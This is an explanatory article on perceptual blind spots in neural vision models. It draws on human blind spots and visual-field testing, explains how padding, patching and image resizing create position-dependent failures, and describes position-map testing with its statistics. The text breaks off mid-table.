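# Perceptual Blind Spots in Neural Vision Models and How to Locate Them

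## Blind spots in human vision and in vision models

Neural vision models learn from examples to label photographs, find objects in video or answer questions about pictures. A perceptual blind spot is a region of the image, or a viewing condition, in which a model systematically fails to register visible content. For example, a detector may miss the same lamp every time it appears in one strip of the image but find it everywhere else. Many of the mistakes these models make follow no known pattern, and those are not blind spots.

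The term "blind spot" comes from the study of human vision, as do some of the methods for locating blind spots in models. Eye doctors have long charted what patients cannot see, including patients who are unaware that anything is missing.

### The eye's blind spot, and why people rarely notice it

Every healthy eye has a blind spot. The optic nerve leaves the eye through the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, and the exit point has no photoreceptors, as *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* explains. Light that lands there has no effect. Edme Mariotte, a seventeenth-century French physicist, first connected the blind spot with the nerve, according to *Humphrey Visual Field* (2025), an entry in the online medical reference StatPearls. The blind spot is about ten full moons wide. In *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023)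 describe it as an ellipse of about 5° by 7°, centred about 15° from the point of gaze, towards the temple.

*Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* describes a simple way to find the blind spot in the right eye. The viewer draws a cross with a black disc some way to its right, closes the left eye, looks at the cross from about 40 cm, and slowly moves their head until the disc vanishes.

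Disease can also cause scotomas, which are areas of lost or reduced sight within the visual field. A scotoma is absolute if the person can't see even the brightest light there, and relative if they can see brighter lights but not dimmer ones. The shape of the loss often points to its cause, and the Merck Manuals' *Types of Visual Field Defects* lists common shapes and their causes. Glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, tends to leave a bow-shaped scotoma that stops at the horizontal midline. Disease of the macula, the centre of the retina, affects central vision. A tumour that presses on the crossing of the two optic nerves removes the outer half of each eye's visual field, while a stroke further back removes either the left half or the right half in both eyes.

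With both eyes open, each eye covers the other's natural blind spot. Even with one eye closed, nothing seems to be missing. The usual explanation is filling-in, in which the brain supplies the missing part of the image from its surroundings. Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, tested how far people trust the result. They showed 24 people two striped patches, one lying partly over a blind spot and the other at the same distance from the centre on the opposite side, and asked which patch had unbroken stripes. When one patch had a visible inset of crosswise stripes, people were right 98.8% of the time. When both patches looked unbroken, the sensible choice was the one away from the blind spot, because only the other could be hiding an inset. People instead favoured the patch over the blind spot, by about 15%.

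Part of that preference had nothing to do with the blind spot. In a second experiment with 27 new people, Ehinger and colleagues found a 6.6% preference for patches well above the blind spot on the same side of the visual field, compared with 12.5% at the blind spot. The rest of the preference does seem to come from the blind spot, and *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports similar overconfidence in dim light, when the centre of the retina is blind because it lacks the right receptors. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence that the eye received any input.

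Peli and colleagues hypothesize that the brain can cut out the lost patch of an image and draw the surroundings together over the gap, rather than always filling it in. This would explain why patients with a small scotoma near the centre of gaze described one shoulder of a person as thinner than the other. They propose testing the hypothesis clinically, and the evidence so far is that their simulated pictures match what patients report.

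Patients rarely see the black patches that textbooks use to depict visual field loss. In *Assessment of patient perception of glaucomatous visual field loss*, Fujitani, Su and colleagues (2017) examined 88 eyes with glaucoma damage near the centre of the field and asked the patients to describe what they saw on a printed grid. For 17 eyes (19%) the patients noticed nothing wrong, and for only 4 (5%) did they report anything black or dark. Most described blurred or missing parts. The unnoticed losses were milder on average, but some patients with severe loss also report no problem. *The Invisibility of Scotomas I* describes three patients who had only a central window of 5°, 10° and 20° left. All three drove regularly and denied any restriction of their sight, though one of them, a travelling salesman, had had four minor collisions in the past year.

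### How clinicians map a visual field

Because asking the patient is not enough, clinicians map the visual field with perimetry, which presents lights at many positions and records which ones the patient sees. The National Academies' *Visual Field Assessment and Disability Evaluation* (2025) describes the common static form. The patient rests their chin in front of an evenly lit bowl, with one eye covered, and keeps the other eye on a central target. The machine projects small spots of light one at a time at fixed positions, and the patient presses a button when they see one.

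At each position the machine looks for the threshold, the brightness at which the patient sees the light half of the time. StatPearls gives the usual staircase. If the patient misses the opening light, the machine brightens it in steps of 4 decibels until the patient responds, dims it in steps of 2 until the patient stops responding, and brightens it by 1 until the response returns. The last value is the threshold. Decibels run backwards here, as the formula in Verma, Le Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *RLPeri*, makes plain:

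$$dB = 10 \cdot \log_{10}(L_{max}/L)$$

$L_{max}$ is the brightest light the machine can produce, and $L$ is the light at threshold. A patient who needs the full brightness scores 0, and one whose threshold is a thousand times dimmer scores 30. Healthy eyes usually score 30 to 35.

The result is a grid of numbers. The numbers for a healthy eye, plotted as heights, form what doctors call the hill of vision, which peaks at the centre of gaze, slopes down to the edges and has one pit at the natural blind spot. The software subtracts the values expected at the patient's age so that a dent stands out from the ordinary slope.

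A patient can make such a map unreliable by guessing, dozing off or looking around, so the machine mixes in catch trials to detect this. In some it shows no light, and pressing the button counts as a false positive. In others it shows a much brighter light at a position where the patient has already seen one, and not pressing counts as a false negative. The machine also locates the natural blind spot early in the test and later flashes lights into it. A patient who sees them must have moved the eye. Review of Ophthalmology's *back to basics visual field interpretation* gives the example of a patient who responds to 4 of 19 such lights, just over the customary limit of 20%.

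According to Ophthalmology Management's *Visual Field Exam Analysis*, the people who collected the first reference data chose that limit and the other reliability cut-offs with "educated arbitrariness". Catch trials also differ in how much they matter. StatPearls cites an analysis of 10,262 visual fields from patients with glaucoma or suspected glaucoma, in which false positives reduced reliability the most and wandering gaze made no meaningful difference.

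Two weaknesses of perimetry carry over directly to the testing of models. The first is that small defects can fall between test points. The common 54-point pattern spaces its points 6° apart, so a defect 5° wide could lie between two columns and be missed. (For defects near the centre, clinicians switch to a pattern with points 2° apart.) The second is that the result depends on the size of the light. *The value of visual field testing in the era of advanced imaging* shows one patient who never responded to the smallest standard light in the blind spot but responded every time to the largest, presumably because some of the larger light reached working retina. The same article shows a false defect shaped like a clover leaf. The patient's attention had faded, so the four points that the machine tested first came out nearly normal and the later ones around them did not.

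One simpler test, the Amsler grid, needs only a printed card with a 10 cm square of fine lines. The patient holds it at reading distance with one eye closed, looks at a dot in the middle, and marks any place where lines bend, blur or vanish. The grid covers roughly the central 20° of the visual field and costs almost nothing. According to its StatPearls entry, nobody checks the patient's gaze, filling-in can hide gaps in the lines, and the test may miss scotomas smaller than 6°.

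Contrast charts measure how faint a letter can be before a person fails to see it, rather than where in the visual field they fail to see it. On the Pelli-Robson chart, described in *Measuring the Contrast Sensitivity Function in Non-Neovascular and Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, all letters are the same large size, and contrast falls by 0.15 log units with each group of three, from full black to 0.56%. In *Mesopic conditions optimise the detection of visual function loss in drivers*, the examiner encourages guessing until the patient gets a whole group wrong, so that cautious and bold patients get comparable scores. Researchers have since given versions of such tests, and whole neuropsychological batteries, to vision-language models.

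### The models

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. A filter is a square of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, and the grid of sums is that filter's feature map. At the border the filter would hang over the edge, so most designs add a rim of values, often zeros, known as padding. Later layers apply new filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied a traffic-light detector in which 512 filters feed the stage that finds small objects. Each filter's feature map has 45 by 80 positions, and the detector scores each position for the presence of a light.

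A vision transformer first cuts the image into small squares called patches. In *FOVI*, Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) call 224 by 224 pixels a typical image size. An image of that size yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a visual token, and in each layer it updates every token with information from all the others. Doubling the image's width and height produces four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs of patches to compare. This extra computation gives developers a reason to shrink images before the network receives them.

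Either kind of network can serve as a vision encoder, the part of a larger system that turns pixels into feature vectors. CLIP, a family of encoders that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from images paired with captions. Training pulled each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A vision-language model joins a vision encoder to a language model, which receives the visual tokens along with the words of a question and answers in text.

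Researchers often study vision models with linear probes and occlusion tests. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find out what information can be read from them. An occlusion test covers part of an image and measures how much the model's output changes.

### Four meanings of one term

Researchers use "blind spot" for at least four different failures, and a method that finds one of them can be useless for another.

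One kind of blind spot, the most similar to a scotoma, depends on where an object appears in the image. The detector in *Mind the Pad* gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of 7% when the light was in a certain horizontal band. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the whole scene up or down, without otherwise changing the light, the score rose well above the cut-off.

Some failures depend on viewing conditions rather than location. An object that is too small, too faint or too crowded by its neighbours may be missed wherever it appears. *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses the term in a related but more abstract sense, for signals that a convolutional network's design makes hard to detect. A signal that occupies very few of the input values may disappear when the network averages over many of them, and a signal spread thinly over the whole input may escape filters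 that each cover a small area. The paper adds that these gaps do not necessarily cause harm on natural images. Whether they matter depends on the task.

A model can also fail to tell two different images apart. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered a photograph of a goose step by step until people would see a Scottish terrier. A standard convolutional network kept labelling it a goose with very high confidence. They call this under-sensitivity, meaning that the output hardly changes even when the picture changes completely. It is the opposite of the better-known adversarial example, in which a change too slight for people to notice flips the label. It also differs from a scotoma, because the terrier fills the picture and the picture is an artificial one that no camera would produce.

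In the fourth and loosest use of the term, a blind spot is a kind of image on which a model often fails even though it does well on average, such as street scenes at dusk or X-rays from one make of scanner. Researchers call such a group of images a slice if they share a describable property and there are enough of them to measure an error rate. The cause may not be perceptual. For example, a detector may miss people in wheelchairs because its training data included few of them. A high error rate on that slice cannot show whether the model failed to register the wheelchair or registered it and gave it the wrong label.

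### Never encoded, or encoded and not used

When a vision model misses something in an image, the detail may never have reached the model's internal vectors, perhaps because the image was shrunk until a distant sign covered two pixels. It is also possible that the vectors contain the detail but the later stages don't use it. The first problem requires more pixels or a better encoder, while the second may only require training the later stages differently.

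People show a similar split between the information their brains retain and the information they use to make choices. In earlier recordings of brain activity, Ehinger and colleagues had found signs that late stages of processing retain the difference between filled-in and seen content. But participants in their striped-patch experiments made no sensible use of that difference when choosing.

For vision-language models, Venkatraman, Thawakar and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Before Supervision*, build the distinction into their definition of a blind spot. They take an image, a question about it and a candidate region, and compare the model's answer probabilities in three situations: with the full image, with an enlarged crop of the region, and with the full image after blurring the region. The region counts as a blind spot if it meets three conditions:

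- the crop shifts the answer probabilities by at least a set amount;
- the blur shifts them by no more than another set amount;
- the model is less uncertain about the first word-piece of the answer with the crop than with the full image.

The blurring step is a form of occlusion test. If removing a region doesn't change the answer, the region contributed little to it.

They tried this on 6,791 candidate regions from 500 images, measuring shifts with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Over all candidates, cropping and blurring changed the answers by similar amounts (0.359 and 0.387). In the regions that met the conditions, cropping still shifted the answers by 0.265, while blurring shifted them by only 0.016. The conditions select for this pattern, which makes the contrast less impressive.

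Venkatraman and colleagues conclude that the model can encode the content of such regions but fails to use it consistently when it has the full image. The test does not quite establish this, because it enlarges each crop to the size of the original picture. The encoder then gets far more pixels for the region, and the detail may have been absent from the full-image vectors. A region that the encoder lost entirely would pass the blurring condition as easily as one that the language model ignored. The model also writes the questions and trial answers itself, with no answer key, so a sharper answer need not be correct. Better but indirect evidence comes from training on these regions, after which an 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.60 points on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and 3.38 on a test of fine-grained perception. The model had evidently not been exploiting everything in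 the full image, but a gain in the final answers cannot show whether training improved the encoding or the model's use of it.

A linear probe on the full-image vectors addresses the question more directly, but a successful probe shows only that the vectors contain the information, not that the model uses it.

### Where the analogy with the eye breaks

Perimetry depends on a steady gaze, but most vision models have no gaze. They take in the whole image at once and at uniform resolution, as Blauch and colleagues point out, so there is no built-in reason for a model's map to look like a hill. Any slope or dent in it has to be explained by the architecture or the training data. The networks in *FOVI* are exceptions that imitate the eye by sampling densely around a chosen point and thinly elsewhere. One version takes 64 by 64 samples from a 256 by 256 pixel image and looks at up to 20 points in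 turn. A tester would have to control the point of gaze in such a system.

For an ordinary model, the tester can drop the gaze check and keep the other catch trials. There is a precedent in eye clinics, where some newer perimeters follow the retina with a camera and correct for its movements. *Fundus-controlled perimetry (microperimetry)* observes that a light aimed at the blind spot then measures false alarms instead of wandering gaze. The equivalent for a model is an image without the object. If a detector reports a traffic light in such an image, the tester has reason to doubt its other detections. An image with the object large, sharp and central serves the same purpose as the extra-bright light.

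Models do not tire either, so the clover-leaf artefact should not arise. Near threshold, a patient sees the same light only some of the time, and testers use that variation to find the 50% point. Many models, however, always return the same output for the same image, so repeating a trial adds no information. The tester has to vary the background or the object to measure a detection rate.

Language is the hardest difference to work around. A perimetry patient only has to press a button when they see a light, but a vision-language model has to interpret a question. If it miscounts the cups to the left of a plate, it may have missed a cup, confused left with right or misunderstood the question. It can also answer correctly without seeing the cups, by guessing from what kitchens usually contain. A wrong answer is evidence of a blind spot only if the model answers the same question correctly when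 the cups are easy to see.

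## Structural analysis: how padding, patches and resizing weaken parts of an image

A tester can sometimes predict a blind spot from a network's design alone. The filter sizes, padding and input size determine how the network processes each part of an image, and simple arithmetic shows where the processing is uneven. The best-documented example is the traffic-light detector in *Mind the Pad*.

### A traffic light that vanishes between two frames

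A publicly available detector trained on road scenes found a small but visible traffic light in one frame of video. In the next frame, the car had moved forward and the light had shifted slightly along the vertical, and the detector missed it. This puzzled Alsallakh and colleagues, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a small shift should make little difference.

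They began by averaging the detector's feature maps over all the test images. The averages contained sharp lines that matched nothing in the scenes. To isolate the lines, they gave the network an all-zero input. Because this input has no content, any difference between positions must come from the network itself.

The first layer's map was uniform because the zeros in the padding matched the zeros in the image. But each layer also adds constants to its sums, so the second layer received nonzero values and padded them with zeros. Its map had a one-pixel border, with lower values on the left and higher values on the other three sides. The border thickened with each layer, and from about the eighth layer, lines began to spread inwards.

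These lines affected the detector's decisions. The detector gives each position a traffic-light score and a background score. On the all-zero input, it correctly classified every position as background, but in a band near the top the background score was unusually high and the traffic-light score unusually low. A real light in that band therefore starts from a lower traffic-light score than it would elsewhere, which explains the score of 7%.

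Alsallakh and colleagues then made a position map, which shows the same object's detection score at each position in the image. They placed a single traffic light at a different position in each image, ran the detector, and plotted the scores. The detector failed exactly where the light lay inside the band.

Replacing the zeros with symmetric padding, which mirrors the pixels at the border, including the outermost ones, removed the blind band from the position map. Small periodic variations remained because the detector scores a fixed grid of positions. Detection was also still difficult at the right and bottom borders, for an arithmetic reason explained next.

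Retraining the detector with symmetric padding also raised its average precision, a measure of how well it finds lights without raising false alarms. When a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 20%, the score rose from 80.24% to 83.20%. At 50% overlap it rose from 49.58% to 57%, and at 75% from 3.7% to 8.44%. The gains may be larger under the stricter criteria because the lines had also distorted the detector's boxes. These scores cover the whole image, so they don't isolate the improvement in the former blind band.

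Aliasing, like padding, can make a light flicker in and out of detection, as Alsallakh and colleagues point out. When a network keeps only every second value of a feature map, it may lose a small detail, depending on how the detail lines up with the values kept. A position map helps separate the two causes because aliasing should produce a pattern that repeats across the image, while padding should produce a fault tied to the borders.

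### Why a 224-pixel image gets padding on only two sides

Convolutional networks usually shrink their feature maps in stages, often by moving the filter two pixels at a time. The length of the step is called the stride. Suppose a layer has filters $k$ pixels wide, stride $s$ and $p$ pixels of padding on each side, and turns a map of width $h_{i-1}$ into one of width $h_i$. The filter stops at $h_i$ positions and so covers $s(h_i - 1) + k$ pixels. The padded map is $h_{i-1} + 2p$ pixels wide. The filter reaches the padding on both sides in full only if the two widths are equal:

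$$h_{i-1} = s(h_i - 1) + k - 2p$$

With 3 by 3 filters, a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding, this becomes $h_{i-1} = 2h_i - 1$, so the input size must be one less than twice the output size.

An image 224 pixels wide breaks the rule. Padding widens it to 226 pixels, but the filter's 112 stops cover only 2 × 111 + 3 = 225, so the last column of zeros on the right goes unused. The same happens to the last row at the bottom. An image 225 pixels wide is padded to 227, which 113 stops cover completely.

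ResNet and MobileNet, two widely used families of convolutional network, shrink their maps five times. The rule holds at every step only if the input width is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257. A width of 225, for example, shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and then 8. The traditional width for training on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, is 224, which shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and then 7, breaking the rule at every step.

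During training at 224, the filters meet zeros at the top and left of the map but not at the bottom and right, and their weights become lopsided. Alsallakh and colleagues found this by averaging the filters in each layer of three ResNets. They then retrained five networks at 225, adding a single row and column of constant values on randomly chosen sides so that the images held no new information. The asymmetry mostly disappeared, and accuracy rose in all five:

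| Network | Accuracy at 224 | Accuracy at 225 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

Retraining ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at 226 brought no further improvement, which suggests that larger images don't explain the gains. The gains are small, though. An appendix to the same paper lists 76.15% for a ResNet-50 with zero padding at 224, half a point above the figure in the table and higher than the result at 225. The agreement between all five networks is better evidence than any one row. But ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of blind spots, because the objects in those photographs mostly lie away from the edges.

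In a follow-up, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, measured the lopsidedness. They took the average filter $K$ of each layer, scaled it to unit length ($\hat{K}$), and compared it with the seven rotated or reflected versions of itself:

$$S(K) = 1 - \frac{1}{14} \sum_{T} \lVert T(\hat{K}) - \hat{K} \rVert$$

$T$ stands for each of the seven rotations and reflections, and a perfectly symmetric filter scores 1. The score fell sharply at layers with a stride of 2 in a standard ResNet-18. VGG networks, which shrink their maps by keeping the largest value in each small block, showed no such drops.

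The same work shows that ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal a weakness that depends on location. It tested a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, before and after retraining with partial convolution, a method that treats the padding as missing data. The overlap between predicted and true regions barely changed, from 60.5% to 60.7%. But the share of pixels that kept their label when the image was mirrored rose from 91.42% to 93.61%, and the share that kept it when the image was shifted rose from 95.42% to 98.06%.

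Using a model at a different input size from the one it was trained on can also reduce its accuracy. *Mind the Pool*, by Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues, reports that accuracy drops significantly at certain sizes. In ResNet-18 the good and bad sizes alternate periodically, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to downsampling layers that leave part of their input unused. A position map made at one input size may therefore be wrong at another.

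### Counting the routes from each pixel to the output

Zero padding also gives pixels near the border fewer chances to influence the output. To measure this, Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight in a network to 1 and counted the routes from each input pixel to the final layer. In a single layer of 3 by 3 filters, an interior pixel enters nine calculations, because the filter can cover it from nine positions. With zero padding, a pixel on the edge enters six and a corner pixel four. Other kinds of padding give different counts:

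| Padding | Corner | Edge, away from corners | One step diagonally in from corner | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Zeros | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Mirror, repeating the border pixel (symmetric) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrap-around from the opposite side (circular) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mirror, without repeating the border pixel (reflect) | 4 | 6 | 16 | 9 |

The differences grow with depth. In a plain stack of zero-padded layers with a stride of 1, a corner pixel has 4/9 (44%) as many routes as an interior pixel after one layer, 25/81 (31%) after two and 169/729 (23%) after three. The weakened rim also widens by a pixel with each layer, so it is twice as wide in ResNet-101 as in ResNet-50, which has half as many such layers. The rim takes up a larger share of a small image than of a large one. Uneven padding makes it lopsided. In ResNet-50, an input of 257 by 257 pixels gives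 a symmetric map, while 256 by 256 leaves pixels at the bottom and right with fewer routes.

Path counting therefore predicts an even centre and a weak border. Alsallakh and colleagues think this partly explains why detectors struggle with small objects near the edge, and lights near the border did become easier to detect under symmetric padding. But path counting would not have located the blind band, because the counts fall steadily towards the edge. They predict the worst detection at the very top of the image, whereas moving the scene further up made the missing light detectable again. Path counting treats all routes equally, although some matter far more than others in a trained network. Running the detector on an all-zero input revealed the band because that test used the detector's actual weights.

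### The effective receptive field

Researchers can also ask which pixels affect a single output unit. The unit's theoretical receptive field contains every pixel with a route to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that most of those pixels have little effect on the unit. They measured the influence of a pixel $x_{i,j}$ on the central output unit $y_{0,0}$ by the derivative $\partial y_{0,0} / \partial x_{i,j}$, or how much the unit's value changes when the pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the area where this influence is more than negligible.

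Pixels in the middle of the field have many routes to the unit and those on its rim have few. In a stack of $n$ layers with equal weights and a stride of 1, the influence approaches a bell curve, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

For twenty layers of 3 by 3 filters, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide, but $\sigma$ is only about 3.7 pixels. Roughly 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the middle 15 pixels. Adding layers widens the theoretical field in proportion to $n$, but it widens the bell curve only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so a deeper network uses a smaller fraction of its field.

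The formula describes a simplified network before training, and training changes the result. In a ResNet that segments street scenes, each unit in the top layer had a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels across. The effective receptive field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150 during training.

Luo and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may develop something like a fovea, the small central area of the retina that provides sharp vision. Their measurements don't establish that a network favours the centre of the image, because they measured the central output unit, and each unit's bell curve peaks around its own position. A detector uses units all over the image. If a network simply sums its units, the overlapping curves add up to an even plateau with a weaker border, as path counting predicts. The effective receptive field predicts a centre bias only when the output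 depends mainly on the central units. Experiments that move one object across the image have measured position biases that contradict the effective receptive field's predictions.

### Patches and shrunken images

The rule for even padding also applies to the first step of a vision transformer. Cutting an image into 14-pixel patches is the same as applying a filter 14 pixels wide with a stride of 14 and no padding, so the image width must be a multiple of 14. An image 336 pixels wide gives exactly 24 patches per row. At 340 pixels, the model would miss the last four columns of pixels unless the software resized or padded the image first.

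In a vision transformer, each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, and every visual token can exchange information with every other. Counting the paths from each pixel to the output therefore gives no reason to expect weaker perception near the border. The structural risk is that the model loses small objects anywhere in the image.

If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide contains a road sign 20 pixels across, shrinking the photograph to a width of 336 pixels reduces the sign to about 1.7 pixels (20 × 336 / 4,000). The sign then covers less than 1.5% of one 14-pixel patch, and a single token has to represent both the sign and everything around it in the patch. Any lettering is lost at that size, so no later stage of the model can read it. If the sign straddles two patches, it is also split between tokens, and researchers have linked this kind of alignment to failures on dense grids of small items.

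The photograph would have to stay 2,800 pixels wide for the sign to span a whole patch. At 2,800 by 2,100 pixels, it would contain 30,000 patches, compared with 576 for an image of 336 by 336, and the network would have about 2,700 times as many pairs of patches to compare.

*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Krishna Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes different ways that recent open models deal with this problem. The encoder in Google's Gemma 3 accepts only images of 896 by 896 pixels, so a procedure called Pan & Scan cuts large or elongated pictures into crops that it can process. The road sign would be 4.5 pixels wide if the whole photograph were resized to fit the encoder, and 18 pixels wide in a crop that covered a quarter of the photograph's width. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, uses a dynamic resolution instead of a fixed one. The NaFlex version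 of SigLIP 2, an encoder from Google, keeps the picture's original proportions and lets the number of patches vary. A tester needs to know which method a model uses to work out how many pixels an object had when it reached the encoder.

Alam and colleagues attribute Gemma 3's weak results on counting and spatial relations to information lost through its fixed resolution, but their own results make this doubtful. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.525 on TallyQA, a counting test, while seven models they trained on images of only 256 by 256 pixels scored between 0.616 and 0.710. In one of their examples, Gemma 3 put a pair of chopsticks on the wrong side of a bowl, but a model that confuses left and right would make the same mistake.

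### Position codes and encoder training

The main experiments in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* concern how a model records each patch's position in the image. Many vision-language models number the patches in order, as one long row. In a grid 16 patches wide, a patch is therefore one place from its right-hand neighbour but 16 places from the patch directly below it. A two-dimensional position code records the row and column separately. Alam and colleagues added such a code, called 2D-RoPE, to the encoder's attention, the step in which tokens exchange information.

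They also compared four encoders, each with and without 2D-RoPE, in the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 framework. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match whole images with captions. SigLIP 2 adds some training on local detail, mostly late in the process, and AIMv2 learns from the start to generate image patches as well as text.

Changing the encoder made the biggest difference on CountBenchQA, another counting test, where AIMv2 scored 0.739 and CLIP 0.468. On the other six spatial tests AIMv2 was at best slightly ahead of CLIP, and on some it was behind. The position code had a consistent effect on three tests:

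| Encoder | Spatial relations (VSR), without → with 2D-RoPE | Counting (TallyQA) | Counting (CountBenchQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 → 57.2 | 0.707 → 0.654 | 0.468 → 0.290 |
| SigLIP | 54.9 → 57.7 | 0.672 → 0.616 | 0.581 → 0.483 |
| SigLIP 2 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 0.684 → 0.646 | 0.532 → 0.402 |
| AIMv2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 0.710 → 0.690 | 0.739 → 0.719 |

With every encoder, the code improved answers about spatial relations but made counting worse. Alam and colleagues call the overall effect mixed and conclude that it matters where and how a model receives position information.

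These experiments measure spatial reasoning, and the scores are not broken down by the objects' positions. Despite the paper's title, the experiments therefore don't locate a blind spot in any region of the image.

### Whether training makes up for the weakness

Training can offset a structural weakness, but examining the design alone doesn't show whether training has done so. Niemitalo, Rosenberg and colleagues observed this in a network that sharpens satellite images (*Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing*, 2025). They trained it with several kinds of padding and measured the error in strips at increasing distances from the border.

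Zero padding is a poor guess at what lies beyond an image's edge. In a test that used padding to predict values in the network's own feature maps, zeros had up to 40 times the error of replication, which copies the nearest pixel. Yet in the outermost strip of the finished image, the network with replication had 0.1 to 0.5% more error than the one with zero padding. Over the whole image, it had 0.1 to 0.7% less.

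Niemitalo and colleagues hypothesize that the network with zero padding used some of its capacity to correct the border, at the expense of the rest of the image. When they left the outer strips out of the training objective, the network no longer learned to correct the border, and zero padding's error there rose as much as tenfold compared with replication.

Zero padding can also be useful. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that it gives a network more information about absolute position than reflection, replication or circular padding does. A network can use the border to work out position in tasks where location matters, so removing the zeros may hurt performance on those tasks.

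The traffic-light detector was also trained, but its blind band remained. This may be because few training images had a light in that band, so misses there added little to the training loss. Layer sizes are the same whether or not training removes a blind spot, so a tester has to place the object at the predicted location and check whether the model detects it.

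## Position experiments: moving one object across the image

A position map is the most direct test of a suspected blind spot. It requires no access to the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models that only return answers. Alsallakh and colleagues used one to confirm the traffic-light detector's blind band, and other groups have since tested CLIP and vision-language models by moving objects around in images. Their results conflict, with some finding the weakest performance in the middle of the image and others near the edge, and each group attributes the weakness to a different part of the model.

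### How to make a position map

Suppose a tester has cut-out pictures of 100 objects and divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. The tester places each object in each cell in turn, keeping the size, background and question the same. A cell's accuracy is the share of objects the model recognises there, and the 49 accuracies make up the map.

Moving an object can easily change more than its position. An object too close to the border loses part of its outline, and the model may miss it for that reason alone. Software can also trim the image before it reaches the model. The standard preparation for OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, shrinks the shorter side of a picture to the input size, often 224 pixels, and keeps only the central square. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels loses an eighth of its width on each side, so even a perfect model would miss an object there and appear to have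 a blind spot. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked all their cropped photographs by eye to make sure the objects were still visible.

With vision transformers, the tester also has to consider how the object lines up with the patches. An object 14 pixels wide may fill exactly one patch in one cell and overlap four in the next. If the cell width is a multiple of the patch width, the alignment is the same in every cell. Otherwise, the tester can shift each object by a small random number of pixels so that the effect averages out.

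The map also needs both kinds of catch trial, some with the object absent and some with it large and central, and the published experiments show why.

### Telling a weak cell from bad luck

Chance makes every map uneven. If a model is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 images per cell and 90% accuracy, the standard error of each cell's measured accuracy is 3 percentage points. Even if the model performs equally well everywhere, about one cell in twenty will differ from 90% by more than 6 points. On a 7 by 7 grid, a test at the usual 5% level will flag an average of 49 × 0.05, or about 2.5 cells, by chance. If the cells are independent, the probability of at least one false flag is 92%.

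The tester therefore has to either retest suspect cells on new images or set a stricter standard from the start. In a retest, a cell that failed by luck has only a 5% chance of failing again, so the expected number of false flags drops from 2.5 to about 0.12. The stricter standard divides the 5% by the 49 cells, which means a cell has to fall about 10 points below the expected accuracy to count. Detecting smaller dips requires more images per cell, such as 900 for a standard error of 1 point.

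Using the same objects in every cell makes comparisons more precise. If the model recognises 90 of 100 objects in the centre and 80 of 100 different objects in a corner, the 10-point difference is only two standard errors, which is borderline. With the same 100 objects in both places, those totals could mean that the model recognised 12 objects only in the centre and 2 only in the corner. The comparison then depends on those 14 objects, because the other 86 gave the same result in both places, and a split at least this lopsided happens by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

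More images do not help if, as in perimetry, the grid is too coarse to catch a small defect.

### Arrows and animals

*V2R-Bench* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 vision-language models on 428,000 images that vary an object's position, size, orientation and background. One task was to name the object in the picture, and the other was to choose which of eight directions an arrow pointed in. The conference version, *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025), includes position maps for one model family, LLaVA, on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 cells.

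Because of the work on effective receptive fields, Fan and colleagues expected the models to do best in the middle. Instead, all seven models in their comparison did slightly better around the edges:

| Model | Objects, middle | Objects, surroundings | Arrows, middle | Arrows, surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.83% | 1.89% | 15.33% | 18.02% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1.94% | 1.95% | 17.94% | 19.99% |
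| VILA | 1.87% | 1.93% | 16.85% | 17.83% |
| Ovis | 2.07% | 2.11% | 23.77% | 31.08% |
| InternVL | 2.01% | 2.79% | 21.58% | 30.26% |
| Qwen2-VL | 5.78% | 7.02% | 39.36% | 44.08% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 3.72% | 6.58% | 27.19% | 35.88% |

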